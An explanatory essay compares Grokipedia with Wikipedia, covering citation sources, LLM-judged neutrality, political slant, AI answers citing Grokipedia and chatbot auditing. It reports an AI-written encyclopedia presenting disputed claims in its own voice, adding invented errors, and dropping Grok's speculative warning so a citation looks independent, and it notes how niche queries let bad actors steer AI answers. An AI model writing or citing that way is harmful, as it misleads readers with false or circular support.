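Grokipedia is the closest thing to a natural experiment in changing Wikipedia's rule about sources. xAI reused many of Wikipedia's subjects, and often its text, but did not adopt its editors' rulings on which outlets are reliable. Elon Musk had objected to those rulings in particular, arguing that Wikipedia becomes an extension of "legacy media propaganda" by treating such media as valid sources. The effect of dropping the rulings is very hard to isolate, because xAI also replaced the volunteers with a language model and the articles became longer.

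*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles in Grokipedia's launch version with Wikipedia's. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia organization but did the study independently. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. On a scale where 1 means identical, the passages in these articles averaged 0.90 for similarity in meaning to Wikipedia's, compared with 0.77 for the other articles. Some articles without a notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's text down to the grammatical mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

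xAI has since rewritten much of the site. A later comparison by Mohammadi and Yasseri found that about a third of the entries closely resembled Wikipedia's and that Grok had substantially rewritten the rest. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), which studied politics and conspiracy-related topics in the launch version, found that the two sites' accounts of who did what to whom were largely similar. The main differences were in evaluative language, where Grokipedia used more moral terms and put more emphasis on conflict.

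The launch version of Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States defined its subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets, according to Triedman and Mantzarlis. People dispute whether that slant exists, but Grokipedia stated it in its own voice rather than attributing the claim to those who make it.

### How Grokipedia's citations differ

At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia for the same articles. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's. Sources they consider generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Most of the other citations went to outlets that the editors hadn't rated. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia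 cited neither.

Of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics, 21.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted. Longer articles with more citations have more chances to include such a source, so the share of all citations is a fairer comparison. Across the whole site, blacklisted sources made up only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations.

Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list has a more basic problem. xAI created the site because Musk rejected Wikipedia's view of which sources are reliable, so it was bound to do worse by that standard. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used quality scores that other researchers had compiled from several sets of expert ratings. Outlets in the upper part of that scale received 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4% of Wikipedia's, while outlets at the very bottom received three times as large a share on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.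 This second comparison means the result doesn't depend on Wikipedia's editors alone, though Musk might distrust these experts too.

The newest comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026), classifies almost 600,000 citations by type of source. The citations come from 1,000 pairs of heavily edited Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles, collected in September 2026. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia as on Grokipedia. The share of advocacy groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, and the share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high.

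In these articles, Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 34.0. At launch, Grokipedia had more citations than Wikipedia, and 19 of its 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. The site has changed since then, but the two studies also used different methods. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the most-cited sources by web address, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work itself, so a scholarly book cited through Google Books counted as academic. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also sampled articles that Wikipedia's volunteers have worked on for years, and the volunteers may do best on such articles.

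The shift from news towards advocacy groups and social media roughly fits xAI's July 2025 instructions to Grok to distrust the media and consult all parties. But xAI may not use its chatbot prompts to produce Grokipedia, and distrust of the media wouldn't explain the lower share of academic work. That share may be lower because Wikipedia's editors own or borrow printed books that a model searching the web can't open.

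Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that their categories describe a source's type, not its quality. A think tank's report may be better than a newspaper's summary of it.

A cited source may also fail to support the text. In November 2025, PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added line, which said that her father had died in May 2021. Grokipedia cited a 2017 article for this, published about four years before the date it gave for his death.

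### Judgments of Grokipedia's neutrality

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used four language models to rate the biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. All four models, including Grok, rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
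|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% |

*Ratings of articles collected in March 2026.*

The percentages vary far more between judges than between the two encyclopedias, so they mean little on their own. The judges' agreement about which site is more neutral is better evidence, especially as Grok wrote one of the sites. But the researchers gave the judges a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's policy. In a check on 100 pairs, most ratings stayed the same without that definition, though Wikipedia text in the models' training data may still have influenced them. No human raters checked the results.

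Grokipedia's biographies of politicians were more favourable to members of economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were more favourable to members of parties that support gay rights. The paper reports that ideology explains 22% of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's biographies and 6% for Wikipedia's. Both figures overstate the effect of ideology because the calculation also included which model did the rating.

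*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* reports that in February 2026, a program judged 89% of Republican politicians' biographies to sound more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only 53% of Democrats'. The paper explains this difference by the politicians' voting records. Biographies sounded more conservative for politicians with more conservative records, and this trend was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The paper concludes that Grokipedia moves liberals to the left and conservatives to the right instead of favouring a party.

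Their formula shows that the stretching is lopsided. It predicts the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia as 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's ideology score, where negative scores are liberal and a positive shift is to the right. A Republican at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Moderate Democrats, with scores above about −0.3, also move right. A conservative might reply that Wikipedia had placed all of these politicians too far to the left, and comparing two encyclopedias can't show whether that is true.

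The study found no sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, but it compared only 27 of them with 31 others. The program also can't distinguish a text that takes a politician's side from one that describes his positions in detail.

People who have read their own Grokipedia entries give mixed reviews. Larry Sanger found correct information in his that Wikipedia lacked, along with invented errors. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, says hers falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets. She also criticizes the vaccine entry for giving prominence to authors of retracted papers, a case of false balance. But she and Ronald Robertson later wrote that many Grokipedia articles are thorough and well structured.

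### When AI systems cite AI-written pages

Grokipedia's choice of sources also affects people who never visit it, because AI answers cite it. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) cite a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

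The effect may be larger than average on obscure subjects. In January 2026 The Verge reported that several AI products were using Grokipedia for niche or highly specific questions. This is probably because few other pages cover them. Suppose a ranking program picks five pages at random from those that match a question. If 500 good pages and 10 bad ones match, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of the five is bad. If only 2 good pages match along with the same 10 bad ones, at least three of the five must be bad. This can happen even if nobody manipulates the ranking program and the model reports all five pages accurately.

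Anyone who wants to influence AI answers therefore has a better chance with questions that few good pages address. Zhang and colleagues note that businesses already offer to make brands more visible in AI answers. They also found that most of the AI systems cited less popular websites than Google did. That can help a good local newspaper get cited, but it can equally help a site built last month.

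Readers can't edit Grokipedia's articles, but they can suggest changes for Grok to review. Before April 2026, Grok approved or made about three-quarters of the suggested factual updates, and in the early months it typically decided within about three minutes. Thirteen people submitted 42.6% of the suggestions from humans. DiResta and Robertson describe these contributors as committed to improving the site, but someone with worse intentions could have used the same form, and other chatbots might then have cited the result.

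Grokipedia's reviews stopped around April 24, 2026, and DiResta and Robertson found no sign of any change to an article over the next three months. SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June was not added, although several readers suggested it. Updates resumed in September. A chatbot that cited Grokipedia during the freeze could have reported its text accurately and still given the user outdated information.

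Grokipedia also used Grok's own answers as a source, as Grok had when it gave its surname as "MechaHitler". Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the launch version contained 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that people had shared on X. One of them supported a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. The user had begun by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok had ended its answer by warning that some of the material was speculative. Grokipedia omitted the warning. The numbered citation looked like independent support for the sentence but led back to the same model.

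### What outsiders can't see

Wikipedia's editors have stopped accepting Grokipedia as a source, partly because of such circular sourcing, and their discussion of the decision is public. Auditors of chatbots have no comparable record of why a source was cited, and know only what they asked and which links the chatbot returned.

Two chatbots might each answer a question about the high street with four links, none of them to a newspaper that supports the traders. Suppose the first chatbot's search returned 20 pages, including five from such newspapers, but the model cited none of those five, while the second chatbot's search returned no pages from such newspapers. An auditor would record the same result for both. A better instruction to the model might fix the first chatbot but would not help the second, whose developer would have to check the index and the ranking program, and perhaps whether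 those newspapers block the company's software or lack a commercial agreement with it.

Outsiders can narrow down the possibilities by repeating a question with different wording, comparing several products that use the same search engine, or supplying the pages themselves, as DeVerna and colleagues did with PolitiFact's articles. Zhang and colleagues note that Grok and some other systems have begun to display parts of their searches, which would let an auditor compare the pages a system found with those it cited. A full log from the developer would show where a source dropped out, but somebody would still have to check whether the five papers that the first chatbot passed over were less accurate than the four sources it cited.
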